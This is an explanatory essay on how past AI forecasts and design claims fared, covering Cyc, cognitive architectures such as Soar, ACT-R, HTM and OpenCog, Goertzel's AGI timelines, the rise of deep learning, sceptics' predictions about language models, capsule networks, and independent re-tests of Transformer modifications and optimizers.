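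Outside tests could have broken this pattern, but there were few public benchmarks for common sense in the 1980s and 1990s. When suitable ones appeared, Cycorp did not publish scores on them. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Lenat did speak about the field's record at a 2006 symposium on what had gone wrong in AI. According to the abstract, his talk would cover how people come to make false predictions, why AI was so far behind schedule and what part he had played himself.

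### Customers and language models

Cycorp stayed in business for decades, unlike most AI companies of its generation. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems and that, judging by a leaked document, the US National Security Agency had tried to use it to identify terrorist threats. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a type of heart operation). Cyc suggested formal readings, the doctor picked the right ones, and Cyc searched the records.

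The best argument that general knowledge was useful comes from the clinic. Lenat said in 2019 that the work had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. The 95% figure is Cycorp's own, and there was no rival system built for the same job to compare Cyc with, so it doesn't show that the old assertions made the answers better. In 2018 Lenat described Cycorp as "the last surviving large expert system company", so it had succeeded as the kind of business that Cyc was meant to make obsolete. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp still promoted Cyc as an alternative to machine learning, which it criticised for needing large volumes of data and being unable to explain its results.

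Large language models give reason to reconsider Lenat's second claim. In 1995 he gave two test sentences, in which the police arrested the demonstrators because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". Working out who "they" are takes some knowledge of police and demonstrators, which he thought statistics could not supply. Language models now routinely handle such sentences after learning from text, without hand-written axioms. Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat granted in a paper with Marcus that ChatGPT was often better than Cyc at understanding language. They proposed combining the two, with a language model translating English into CycL and Cyc supplying reasoning that people could check. This may yet be useful, but it reverses the original plan, in which a system needed the knowledge before it could read.

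Verdicts since then differ mainly over which part of the idea failed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, but thinks Cyc showed the need to go beyond logic. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) shows that more than thirty researchers still want something like Cyc. They want a resource that many kinds of AI systems could use, which is much more modest than expecting it to start learning by itself.

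### What a funder could have known by 1994

The 1995 date was the easiest part of the estimate to reject. Cyc took about six years to reach its first million assertions. To have ten million by 1995, the team would have had to add nine million in the four years after 1991, more than ten times its earlier pace. Cyc couldn't speed this up by learning from reading, because it was not due to start doing that until it had the ten million. It still had about a million assertions in 1995, partly because the team had re-entered its knowledge in the new language.

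A funder could also have asked what happened to the guess about new frames per article. It was the most informative number in the 1985 plan, but it no longer applied once the team stopped working through the encyclopedia, so no one had to report that it had been too high. From 1993, a funder could also have read expert criticism in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which printed several reviews of a book on Cyc by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, together with their reply.

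Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994 with a list of everyday questions. According to *CYC*, an online account subtitled *Building HAL*, he never got to ask them, and he found the system unstable outside a narrow range of behaviour. One visit is weak evidence, but Lenat himself described most of the Cyc applications he surveyed the following year as "not yet under way".

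None of this proved that common sense could not be written down, and in 1994 no rival method was obviously closer to it. Lenat later recalled starting out "knowing we had little chance of success", and a long shot can be worth funding. But by then a funder had good reason to make further money depend on a test that did not involve reaching a target number of assertions. Outsiders could have spent a few days each year writing a hundred new everyday questions and kept them secret until the test. The team could then have run the questions on the current Cyc and on a copy with half its assertions removed. If the full version had done no better, another million assertions would have been unlikely to help.

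## Cognitive architectures from Soar to OpenCog

Lenat thought machines mainly lacked knowledge, while researchers on cognitive architectures put more emphasis on the mechanisms that use it. A person plays chess, cooks and argues with one brain, so these researchers reasoned that a single fixed set of memories and processes must underlie all human thought. By this reasoning, a computer with an equivalent set would need only knowledge and experience to become intelligent. The researchers have never agreed on which memories and processes belong in the set.

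### How Soar works

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built the first version of Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar took its states and operators from the General Problem Solver. Soar's main novelty was a general way to proceed when it could not determine what to do next.

Soar's long-term memory originally held only *production rules*, which state what to do if certain conditions hold. Its *working memory* describes the current situation in small statements, such as "block A is on the table". *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that this memory, unlike a person's, can hold any number of items. For example, Soar might start with blocks A, B and C on a table and have to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

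1. Every rule that matches working memory fires at once. Rules can add information and suggest operators, but only an operator can change the situation, as *Score* (2023) explains. Here the rules suggest six moves, since each block could go on either of the others.
2. Soar looks for a reason to prefer one move. If it finds one, it makes the move and starts again.
3. If it finds none, it has reached an *impasse*. It automatically creates a *substate*, a smaller problem in which the goal is to choose a move.
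4. In the substate, Soar tries out moves without making them. If A goes onto B first, it has to come off again before B can move. If B goes onto C first, one more move finishes the tower.
5. Soar returns to the original problem with a preference for moving B onto C. *Chunking* then works out which facts the answer depended on and stores them as a new rule. Next time, Soar makes the right move without an impasse.

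Chunking lets Soar avoid repeating its reasoning, but it can only produce rules that the existing ones already imply. In this example, someone had already programmed Soar with what happens when a block moves. Learning could also slow Soar down. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom described "expensive chunks", learned rules that took more time to match than they saved.

Soar's original design relied on one kind of long-term memory and one kind of learning, called chunking. Later versions added separate memories for facts and past episodes, and a way to learn from rewards, so Soar's designers had underestimated how much machinery they would need. *CogRec* (2025) combines Soar with a large language model to recommend products. When Soar reaches an impasse, it queries the language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule.

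### Explaining people and building minds

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued that psychology had enough experimental results to start explaining them with a single theory. He thought one set of mechanisms should account for everything from pressing a button when a light comes on to solving a logic puzzle. He offered Soar as a candidate, mainly to show that such a theory was possible, and did not claim it was the final one.

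This claim is more careful than Simon's 1957 forecasts, and it is about explaining people. But Soar's builders also wanted a machine with general intelligence, and a design can succeed at explaining people without producing one. Newell's criteria for a good theory included learning, language, self-awareness and a large store of knowledge.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how testable the first aim can be. It has several small *buffers*, for example for the current goal and for a fact it has just remembered. Rules respond to what is in the buffers. If several rules match, ACT-R picks the one that experience has shown to be most useful. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that ACT-R also models how long it takes to remember something. In its simplest form, a fact's *activation* is

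*A* = ln Σⱼ *tⱼ*^(−0.5)

where *tⱼ* is the time since the fact's *j*-th use. The time to retrieve it is *Fe*^(−*A*), where *F* is a constant. For a fact that someone has used only once, this equals *F*√*t*, so waiting four times as long should double the retrieval time. A psychologist can measure this in an afternoon and may find that it is wrong. Researchers have compared ACT-R models with people's response times, errors and even brain scans, and many of the models fit well.

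A good fit is weak evidence for general intelligence, however, because a model that recalls words at the same speed as a student may still be unable to do anything else the student can do. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) warn in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* that comparisons between models and people usually rely on few human data points and test one narrow aspect of an ability. Researchers often have to guess what participants already knew, and may have to convert what participants saw into a form the program can read.

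### Eighty-four designs and a rough base rate

Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite an estimate of about 300 cognitive architectures. They studied 84 of them, almost all of which had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers. Forty-nine were still active, and the average project had been running for about 15 years.

A survey of cognitive architectures found more than 900 projects that used them. Over a third were psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. The rest included work on games, language, vision and simulated soldiers. Almost half of the architectures had no vision at all, and only seven supported any creative ability. Researchers usually built a separate model for each new task, so what a system learned on one task did not help it with the next. One exception was SPA, an architecture built from simulated neurons, which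 performed eight unrelated tasks.

Different groups rarely used the same test. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, was the only experiment that more than a few architectures reproduced, and even those reproductions used different human data. The field therefore had almost no way to tell which designs were better. Kotseruba and Tsotsos call proper experimental validation the field's most pressing problem and trace complaints about it to the early 1990s.

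None of the 84 architectures came close to covering even the survey's limited range of abilities. But few aimed at general intelligence. The survey lists seven that explicitly did, including Soar, ACT-R and Goertzel's CogPrime, and none has reached it in the ten years since. Their failure is weaker evidence against these architectures than it may seem, because if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, all seven would still fail 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

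A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a forecast by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It gives the next design a 1 in 9 chance (11%) based on the seven, or 1 in 86 (about 1%) based on all 84. The 1% figure is unfairly low because it includes projects that never shared the seven's goal, while the 11% figure leaves out ambitious designs that never got far enough to enter the survey. Based on the record of similar projects, a few per cent seems a fair estimate for a new design of this kind.

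### Hawkins's model of the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, creator of the PalmPilot handheld computer, based his architecture on the brain. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that every region of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs essentially the same procedure, remembering sequences and predicting what comes next. He thought symbolic AI and the neural networks of the day had both fallen short because researchers had not first learned how the brain works. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta to turn the theory into software called *hierarchical temporal memory* (HTM).

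A typical HTM has 2,048 columns of 32 cells, and each input switches on about 40 columns. Within a column, different cells stand for the same input in different contexts. If the system has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY, C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, so HTM can predict D after ABC and Y after XBC. When an input arrives that no cell predicted, every cell in its columns switches on, which marks the input as unexpected.

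This makes HTM suitable for spotting unusual events in a stream of data, such as signs that a server is about to fail. In 2015 Numenta published a benchmark for this task with 58 data files. HTM has scored about 70 out of 100 on it, while a detector from Twitter scored 47 and another entry came within a point of HTM. Numenta had designed the test itself, and in 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued that this and several other popular benchmarks contained trivial or wrongly labelled examples. HTM has also predicted demand for taxis and recognised handwriting and faces, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos found no work on HTM that addressed reasoning.

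Hawkins was right that prediction is a powerful way to learn, since large language models learn mainly by predicting text. His doubts about ordinary neural networks held up much less well, because those networks went on to do far more than HTM without copying the cortex. By 2023 Numenta was selling software to run language models faster on ordinary processors.

### Goertzel's dates and budgets

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, has been unusually open about how much time and money he would need to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He began with Webmind, a company that had about 45 people doing AGI research between 1998 and 2001. He then worked on the Novamente Cognition Engine and, from 2008, on the open-source platform OpenCog and CogPrime, a design for it.

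| Date | Goertzel's forecast | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A "positive Singularity", in which AI goes far beyond human intelligence and people benefit, within ten years | A real effort | No |
| About 2007 | Powerful AGI from Novamente, possibly within five years | Enough funding | No, and Novamente stayed short of money |
| Late 2000s | Human-level AGI from OpenCog in 3 to 10 years | $10 million a year would be ample, and $1.5 million might do | No, with only a small team |
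| 2010 | A robot or virtual child with a toddler's intelligence in about five years | $25 million in the United States, or $10–13 million elsewhere | No, and nobody funded the full plan |
| Spring 2026 | Human-level AGI in 12–18 months, or "easily" 36–48 | None | Due between 2027 and 2030 |

The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel, three years after the first of these forecasts, told an audience that he had just seven years left. He had kept the same date and the same caveat about effort.

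Most of these forecasts are untested rather than false, if we judge a plan by what it achieves with the resources its author asked for. The 2010 budget would have paid for 33 people, including ten AI programmers and five engineers to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines. Goertzel thought that every part of the design was very likely to work roughly as expected, and that if the parts worked, the whole should too. But a design can be unlikely to work even when each of its parts is very likely to. If a design has ten essential parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, there is only a 35% chance that they all work.

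Some experts found the design convincing in theory. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* called CogPrime "the most promising route to reach AGI". Its argument was that CogPrime roughly reproduces AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. This is little evidence that CogPrime would work, because the hard part is getting close to the ideal with a real computer.

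### Cognitive synergy

OpenCog stores facts, goals and procedures in one large network that several processes share. One draws uncertain inferences, another evolves small programs and keeps the best, and a third selects which items get attention. Each process alone would have too many possibilities to search. Goertzel's answer is *cognitive synergy*, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes as processes for different kinds of memory helping each other overcome this problem. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes it more simply as processes helping each other when they get stuck. For example, if there were too many inferences to try, the attention process could pick out the few that mattered to the current goal.

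Synergy is a reasonable goal, but the question is whether OpenCog's particular processes would achieve it. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines synergy mathematically and points to places in OpenCog where it might occur, but leaves a detailed account of how it works in the design to a future paper.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggested that synergy among a system's components might explain why it is hard to measure how close an unfinished system is to human-level AGI. They imagined a mind with ten critical components. With only eight it might be badly impaired, and with six or seven it could hardly do anything. A simple program built for any given task would beat the unfinished mind at that task. They concluded that a lack of impressive intermediate results might not mean a project was on the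 wrong path.

They may be right, but then a funder could not tell a good unfinished design from a bad one. The argument also undermines confidence in the design itself. Goertzel and Wigmore called general intelligence "tricky", meaning that a small change to a system's parts can transform its behaviour. If so, nobody should expect to get the parts right on paper. In a comment on their article, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore similarly warned that a project could get stuck where no small change improves it. He preferred to stay close to the human design, which evolution had already tested. Goertzel replied that careful analysis could still find a design that works.

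### From OpenCog to Hyperon

By 2010 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about 40% of CogPrime, mostly the parts useful to paying clients. Applications of his designs included a document sorter and a virtual dog that played fetch. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu later described ambitious architectures in general as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) presented a system they had redesigned from the ground up, partly so that it could handle larger problems. The 2010 plan had relied on extending the old software, so even with full funding it might well have run into the same trouble with larger problems. The team believed that Hyperon could reach human-level AGI and that language models, "or anything centered on these", could not.

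In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, released a first test version of Hyperon, with fast versions of the knowledge network and of MeTTa, a programming language for that network. In spring 2026 Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that his team had these ready, among other ingredients, but was still working to build a full human-level architecture on top of them. His forecast of 12 to 18 months was about human-level AGI in general. If somebody reaches it in 2027 with a scaled-up neural network, his forecast will have been correct even though he was wrong about the architecture.

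By summer 2026 Goertzel's team was running OmegaClaw, a system of agents that combine language models with Hyperon's knowledge network and reasoning. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel (2026) called it "not yet an AGI" and said the team did not yet have a set of tests to measure its progress.

### The underfunding reply and a fair test

Defenders of these projects say that nobody ever funded them properly. They have a point, since Goertzel's team was far smaller than the teams at companies building language models. Neural networks also made little progress in the 1970s, when few people worked on them.

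Lack of money is harder to blame for Soar's shortcomings, because the US military supported it for years. In a large exercise in 1997, a version called TacAir-Soar flew simulated combat aircraft. It was an impressive program, but people had written its more than 5,000 rules by hand, so Soar had not escaped the problem that Cyc was trying to solve. SingularityNET raised $36 million by selling digital tokens in 2017, more than Goertzel's entire 2010 budget, though this also had to pay for an online marketplace for AI services. Even sympathetic experts doubted that money was the main obstacle. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that people surveyed at a 2009 conference on AGI were sceptical that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

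In a fair test, a team would get the budget and time it asked for, and the criteria for failure would be set beforehand. As with Cyc, outsiders would set the tasks and keep them secret. Good tests are easier to find than they were in 2011. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against several proposed measures of general intelligence. One was ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

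The test would also have to check for synergy, which Goertzel now proposes to do by running a system with different combinations of components. Suppose it scores 40 without components X and Y, 43 with X, 42 with Y and 60 with both. Separately they add 3 and 2 points, but together they add 20, so 15 points come from the combination. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 versions, but the complete system and ten copies, each missing a different component, would be enough to show whether each component matters.

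Goertzel also now expects a good component to improve results on many measures as soon as a team adds it, even if the largest gains come later. This is a marked change from 2011, and it means funders no longer have to wait for the complete system to test his approach. They could start by comparing OmegaClaw with the language model it uses, giving that model the same computing power and ordinary tools for storing notes. If the two did equally well, Hyperon's components would not be adding anything yet.

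## Deep learning: confident bets, confident doubts and many failed improvements

The language models that OmegaClaw uses, and would have to outperform, are deep neural networks. No other family of architectures has been nearly as successful, so experts ought to have their best record here. Some backed deep learning in writing years before it worked, but they also made confident mistakes about the details. Independent tests have found little or no benefit in most of the improvements proposed since.

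### Neural networks before 2012

By the 1990s neural networks were out of academic fashion again, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped revive them in 1986, recalls in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* that everybody else called them "a ridiculous thing to study". A record from Bell Labs is better evidence because it was written at the time.

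On 14 March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik and Larry Jackel signed two bets there, each for a dinner. Vapnik, who had helped invent the support vector machine, a rival method with a tidier mathematical theory, bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would understand mathematically why big networks trained on large databases worked as well as they did. Yann LeCun witnessed the bets. Vapnik and Jackel each lost the one he had proposed. Vapnik knew as much about learning theory as anyone, but the lack of a theory for neural networks was a poor guide to whether people would keep using them.

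In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and LeCun argued the opposite in a paper on how to scale learning algorithms. They said support vector machines and similar methods were fundamentally limited because they generalise mainly to inputs close to their training examples, so a complicated task would need an impossible number of examples. They wrote that networks with many layers had the potential to generalise further. They gave no date or test, but they specified which designs would fall short and why.

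The decisive result came in 2012 from Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Hinton's lab. In the ImageNet competition, programs trained on more than a million labelled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Krizhevsky's network missed the right answer 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. It had 650,000 units and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The next year, almost everyone in the competition used neural networks. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected faster chips and bigger datasets to be enough to improve their results. By 2017 many contenders had error rates of about 5%, though new designs had also contributed.

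Hinton was right about deep networks but less right about how to train them. In 2006 his group had revived interest in them by *pre-training* them one layer at a time on unlabelled data, and he expected this unsupervised learning to be crucial. But Krizhevsky's network learned only from labelled data. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Andrew Ng recalls that Hinton's influence led him to spend much of his early work at Google on unsupervised learning, and Hinton replies, "I may have misled you."

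Pre-training later returned with large language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Hinton told Ng that predicting the next item in a series counted as supervised learning, because the item acts as the label. But in Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI* (2021), he described the same kind of training in GPT-3 as unsupervised. So whether his forecast was right depends on which description one uses.

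Hinton also told Ng's students that if their intuitions about what to research are good, they should follow them, and if not, it doesn't matter what they do. This may be sensible advice for a researcher who has to work on something, but a funder can choose among many people's intuitions and needs to know whose are good.

### The Transformer and the bet on size

Nearly all leading language models descend from the *Transformer*, which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words with one another at once, using an operation called *attention*:

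Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The tables *Q*, *K* and *V* hold these lists for the whole sentence, and *d* is the length of a key. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values.

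Hinton's example is the word "may", which can be a month or a verb like "might". If its query scores 2 against "June" and 0 against two other words, after division by √*d*, the attention weights are 79%, 11% and 11%. The new description of "may" therefore comes mostly from "June" and becomes more month-like. Training, rather than a programmer, determines these scores by adjusting the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

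In "Attention Is All You Need", Vaswani and his colleagues claimed little beyond their results and did not forecast that their design would take over the field. Their largest model beat the previous best score for English–German translation by about two BLEU points, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. They said they were excited about the future of attention-based models and planned to try them on images, audio and video, where they later worked very well. They also wanted to make text generation less sequential, but most language models still produce text one piece at a time.

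Other researchers had already made bolder claims about size. Ilya Sutskever, one of Krizhevsky's co-authors, said in a 2014 conference talk that if you have a large dataset and train a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". This was a good guide to investment, although he did not define success. Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that general methods which exploit growing computing power win in the long run. He was not betting on language models, which he has since criticised as the wrong route to intelligence.

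The most precise claim came from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in January 2020. After measuring how the error of language models fell as the models grew, they wrote that their results strongly suggested larger ones would "continue to perform better". OpenAI soon tested this with GPT-3, which had 175 billion *parameters* (adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It was much better, and later models were better still. But in their report on GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers warned that scaling up might eventually run into the limits of training on text prediction.

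Kaplan's claim was correct. The stronger claim that size alone would take language models to human-level intelligence is harder to judge, because nobody has relied on size alone. Since 2024 leading companies have also trained their models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Sutskever himself said in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end, because the supply of text on the internet was no longer growing fast enough.

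### What language models were not supposed to do

In July 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people stranded on separate islands. When a bear attacks one of them and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2 and got nonsense. Language models now give sensible advice in such cases, so the example failed as a capability claim. The philosophical claim that these models do not learn meaning may still be true. Better answers cannot refute it, because it does not say which answers a model without meaning would be unable to give.

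LeCun gave a simpler example in a January 2022 podcast interview. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. Some may have learned the answer from discussions of his example, but current models also handle new variations on it.

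His more general argument, which he presented in March 2023, concerns the way language models write. They produce one *token* (a word or part of a word) after another. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" without a major redesign. The Decoder reports that he later debated Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who defended the current architecture, and again said the flaw was in how the models make predictions.

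LeCun's arithmetic is right, but he assumes that a model can never recover from an error. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate drops to one in 100,000, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right 90% of the time. Models trained to reason at length do correct earlier errors, while still producing one token at a time. The mathematical proofs of 2026 would be almost impossible if LeCun's assumption held, because a single uncorrected mistake can ruin a proof.

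A third group of sceptics tested planning. In February 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues argued, in a paper whose title began *LLMs Can't Plan*, that language models could neither make plans by themselves nor check them. One of their tests used problems about stacking blocks, like the one that Soar solves. That September they tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the standard block problems but only 52.8% when the actions had misleading names. The drop suggests that the model relied partly on familiar wording.

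Kambhampati's group classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model". This was partly justified, since its makers had changed how it learned. But o1 was still a Transformer that wrote one token at a time. A funder who had given up on such models for planning because of the paper's title would have been wrong within seven months.

LeCun's current doubts are narrower and have held up better. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a speech he gave in Seoul in October. He said that predicting the next word works excellently for programming and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much less predictable than language. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody has a robot that can do a task without training for it, or a "level 5" car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. He said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of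 practice.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has spent sixteen years watching things move. Still, people learn physical skills from far less data than machines do, and language models' success at mathematics doesn't show that more text would close the gap. Language models also still confidently state falsehoods, as LeCun warned in 2023.

His broadest claim is still unresolved. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an approach he considers essentially a dead end. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had similar doubts about scaling up current methods. But his claim sets no date by which it could be judged, and it is unclear whether success by a language model joined to a system trained on video would count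 against it.

### Hinton's capsules

When Hinton spoke to Ng, he was about to publish his idea for the *capsule network*. He said that he really believed in it, that nobody else did and that journals and conferences kept rejecting his papers about it. He added that when other people call an idea complete rubbish, that's the sign of a really good one, "unless you're wrong".

A capsule is a small group of units that describes one part of an object. The length of the group's output stands for the probability that the part is present, and its direction stands for properties such as position and angle. Suppose one capsule detects a possible eye and another a possible nose. Each predicts where the whole face should be. If the predictions agree, *routing* strengthens the connections from both capsules to a face capsule. Hinton expected this to help networks recognise objects from new angles without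 needing training examples from every angle.

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) reported encouraging results. On handwritten digits, its capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for an ordinary network with more than four times as many parameters. It also did better on overlapping digits, with an error rate of 5.2% against 8.1%. On digits distorted in ways neither network had been trained on, it got 79% right and the ordinary one 66%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, about what ordinary networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on it.

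Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues saw "fundamental representational reasons" for thinking that capsules were a better approach, but expected to need many more small insights before capsules could beat mature technology. Hinton sounded surer in the press. "History is going to repeat itself," he told the New York Times, adding "I think", according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017). Gary Marcus welcomed the work but thought it was too early to tell how far the architecture would go, according to a WIRED article quoted in the pbokelly blog post *Google's Artificial-Intelligence Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks* (2017).

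Marcus's caution was justified. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five routing methods and found that they often did worse than setting the connection strengths uniformly or at random. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 versions and found that the capsules did not organise themselves into parts and wholes. In a typical network with 16 capsules in each hidden layer, only about six in the last hidden layer were still active after training. In the middle layers, most capsules sent their output to nearly the same place whatever the picture showed.

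The best capsule system that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess, roughly what Krizhevsky's network had achieved in 2012. Leading ordinary networks and Transformers scored about 90%. By 2021 Hinton's group had moved to a version that learned without labels and used Transformers to help identify the parts. "We thought it would be easy to get things working," he said of the original approach. His confidence in capsules was impressive because he had been right about neural networks when most experts were wrong, but the ImageNet results were better evidence of how well capsules worked than his record was.

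### Re-testing the improvements

Capsules were an unusually bold proposal. Researchers more often change one part of a Transformer, show that the change helps in their own experiments and expect others to get the same benefit. That expectation is a design-stage claim when the others use different software, different tasks or much larger models.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer. They built each change into the same 223-million-parameter model and trained it on the same text, with the same settings in almost every case. They then compared the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most changes didn't meaningfully improve the model. Of the 51 variants reported, 15 finished pre-training with a lower error than the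 unmodified Transformer, a few of them by very little. Some variants were meant to save memory or computing time rather than reduce error, so 15 in 51 isn't quite a success rate.

The changes that helped were mostly simple, or made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same software. The last group suggests that a lot can depend on details that never appear in a paper. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques whether the implementations were correct, and all six who replied said yes.

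A new design may need its own settings to perform well. Narang and colleagues tested this by running 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Two of them improved on the first attempt. The error fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer scored 2.182 after the same amount of training.

One of the clearest successes came with no explanation. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) multiplied two signals together inside each layer instead of using one. Noam Shazeer, who had also worked on the original Transformer, reported that this helped and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Narang and colleagues confirmed the benefit with SwiGLU, one of his variants, which lowered their error from 1.838 to 1.789 with almost no loss of speed. SwiGLU is now standard in many language models, although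 *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood. The evidence for Shazeer's variants was much better than the evidence for capsules, even though capsules came with an elegant argument.

A study of newer changes had similar results. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 modified designs with an unmodified baseline at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores varied by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found two clear improvements, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points on a set of 12 tests. One of the two broke down in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters. They did not tune the settings for each design, so they may have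 missed some real gains.

Tuning can also create gains that aren't real. An *optimizer* is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes in its weights during training. Most language models have used AdamW, and inventors of rival optimizers have commonly claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care on models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and with varying amounts of training data.

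Changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast on a small model. An inventor who tuned a new optimizer but not AdamW could therefore have reported a twofold speed-up for an optimizer that was no better. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. These speed-ups measure the data needed to reach a given error. The alternatives also do up to about 10% more work per step, even in good implementations, which could cancel most of the gain at the larger size.

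An earlier optimizer, *LAMB* (2019), was also supposed to beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when a model processes very many examples at once. But *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reports that a better-tuned Adam reached an error of 1.277 on one such task, compared with 1.342 for LAMB.

Re-tests can also disagree with each other. Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers in 2025 too, and found that Muon, one of the stronger rivals in Wen and colleagues' tests, lost to two others. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how many tokens each group processed per step and how it tuned the settings. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train its very large Kimi K2 model, so at least one developer found it worthwhile at a size neither group had tested.

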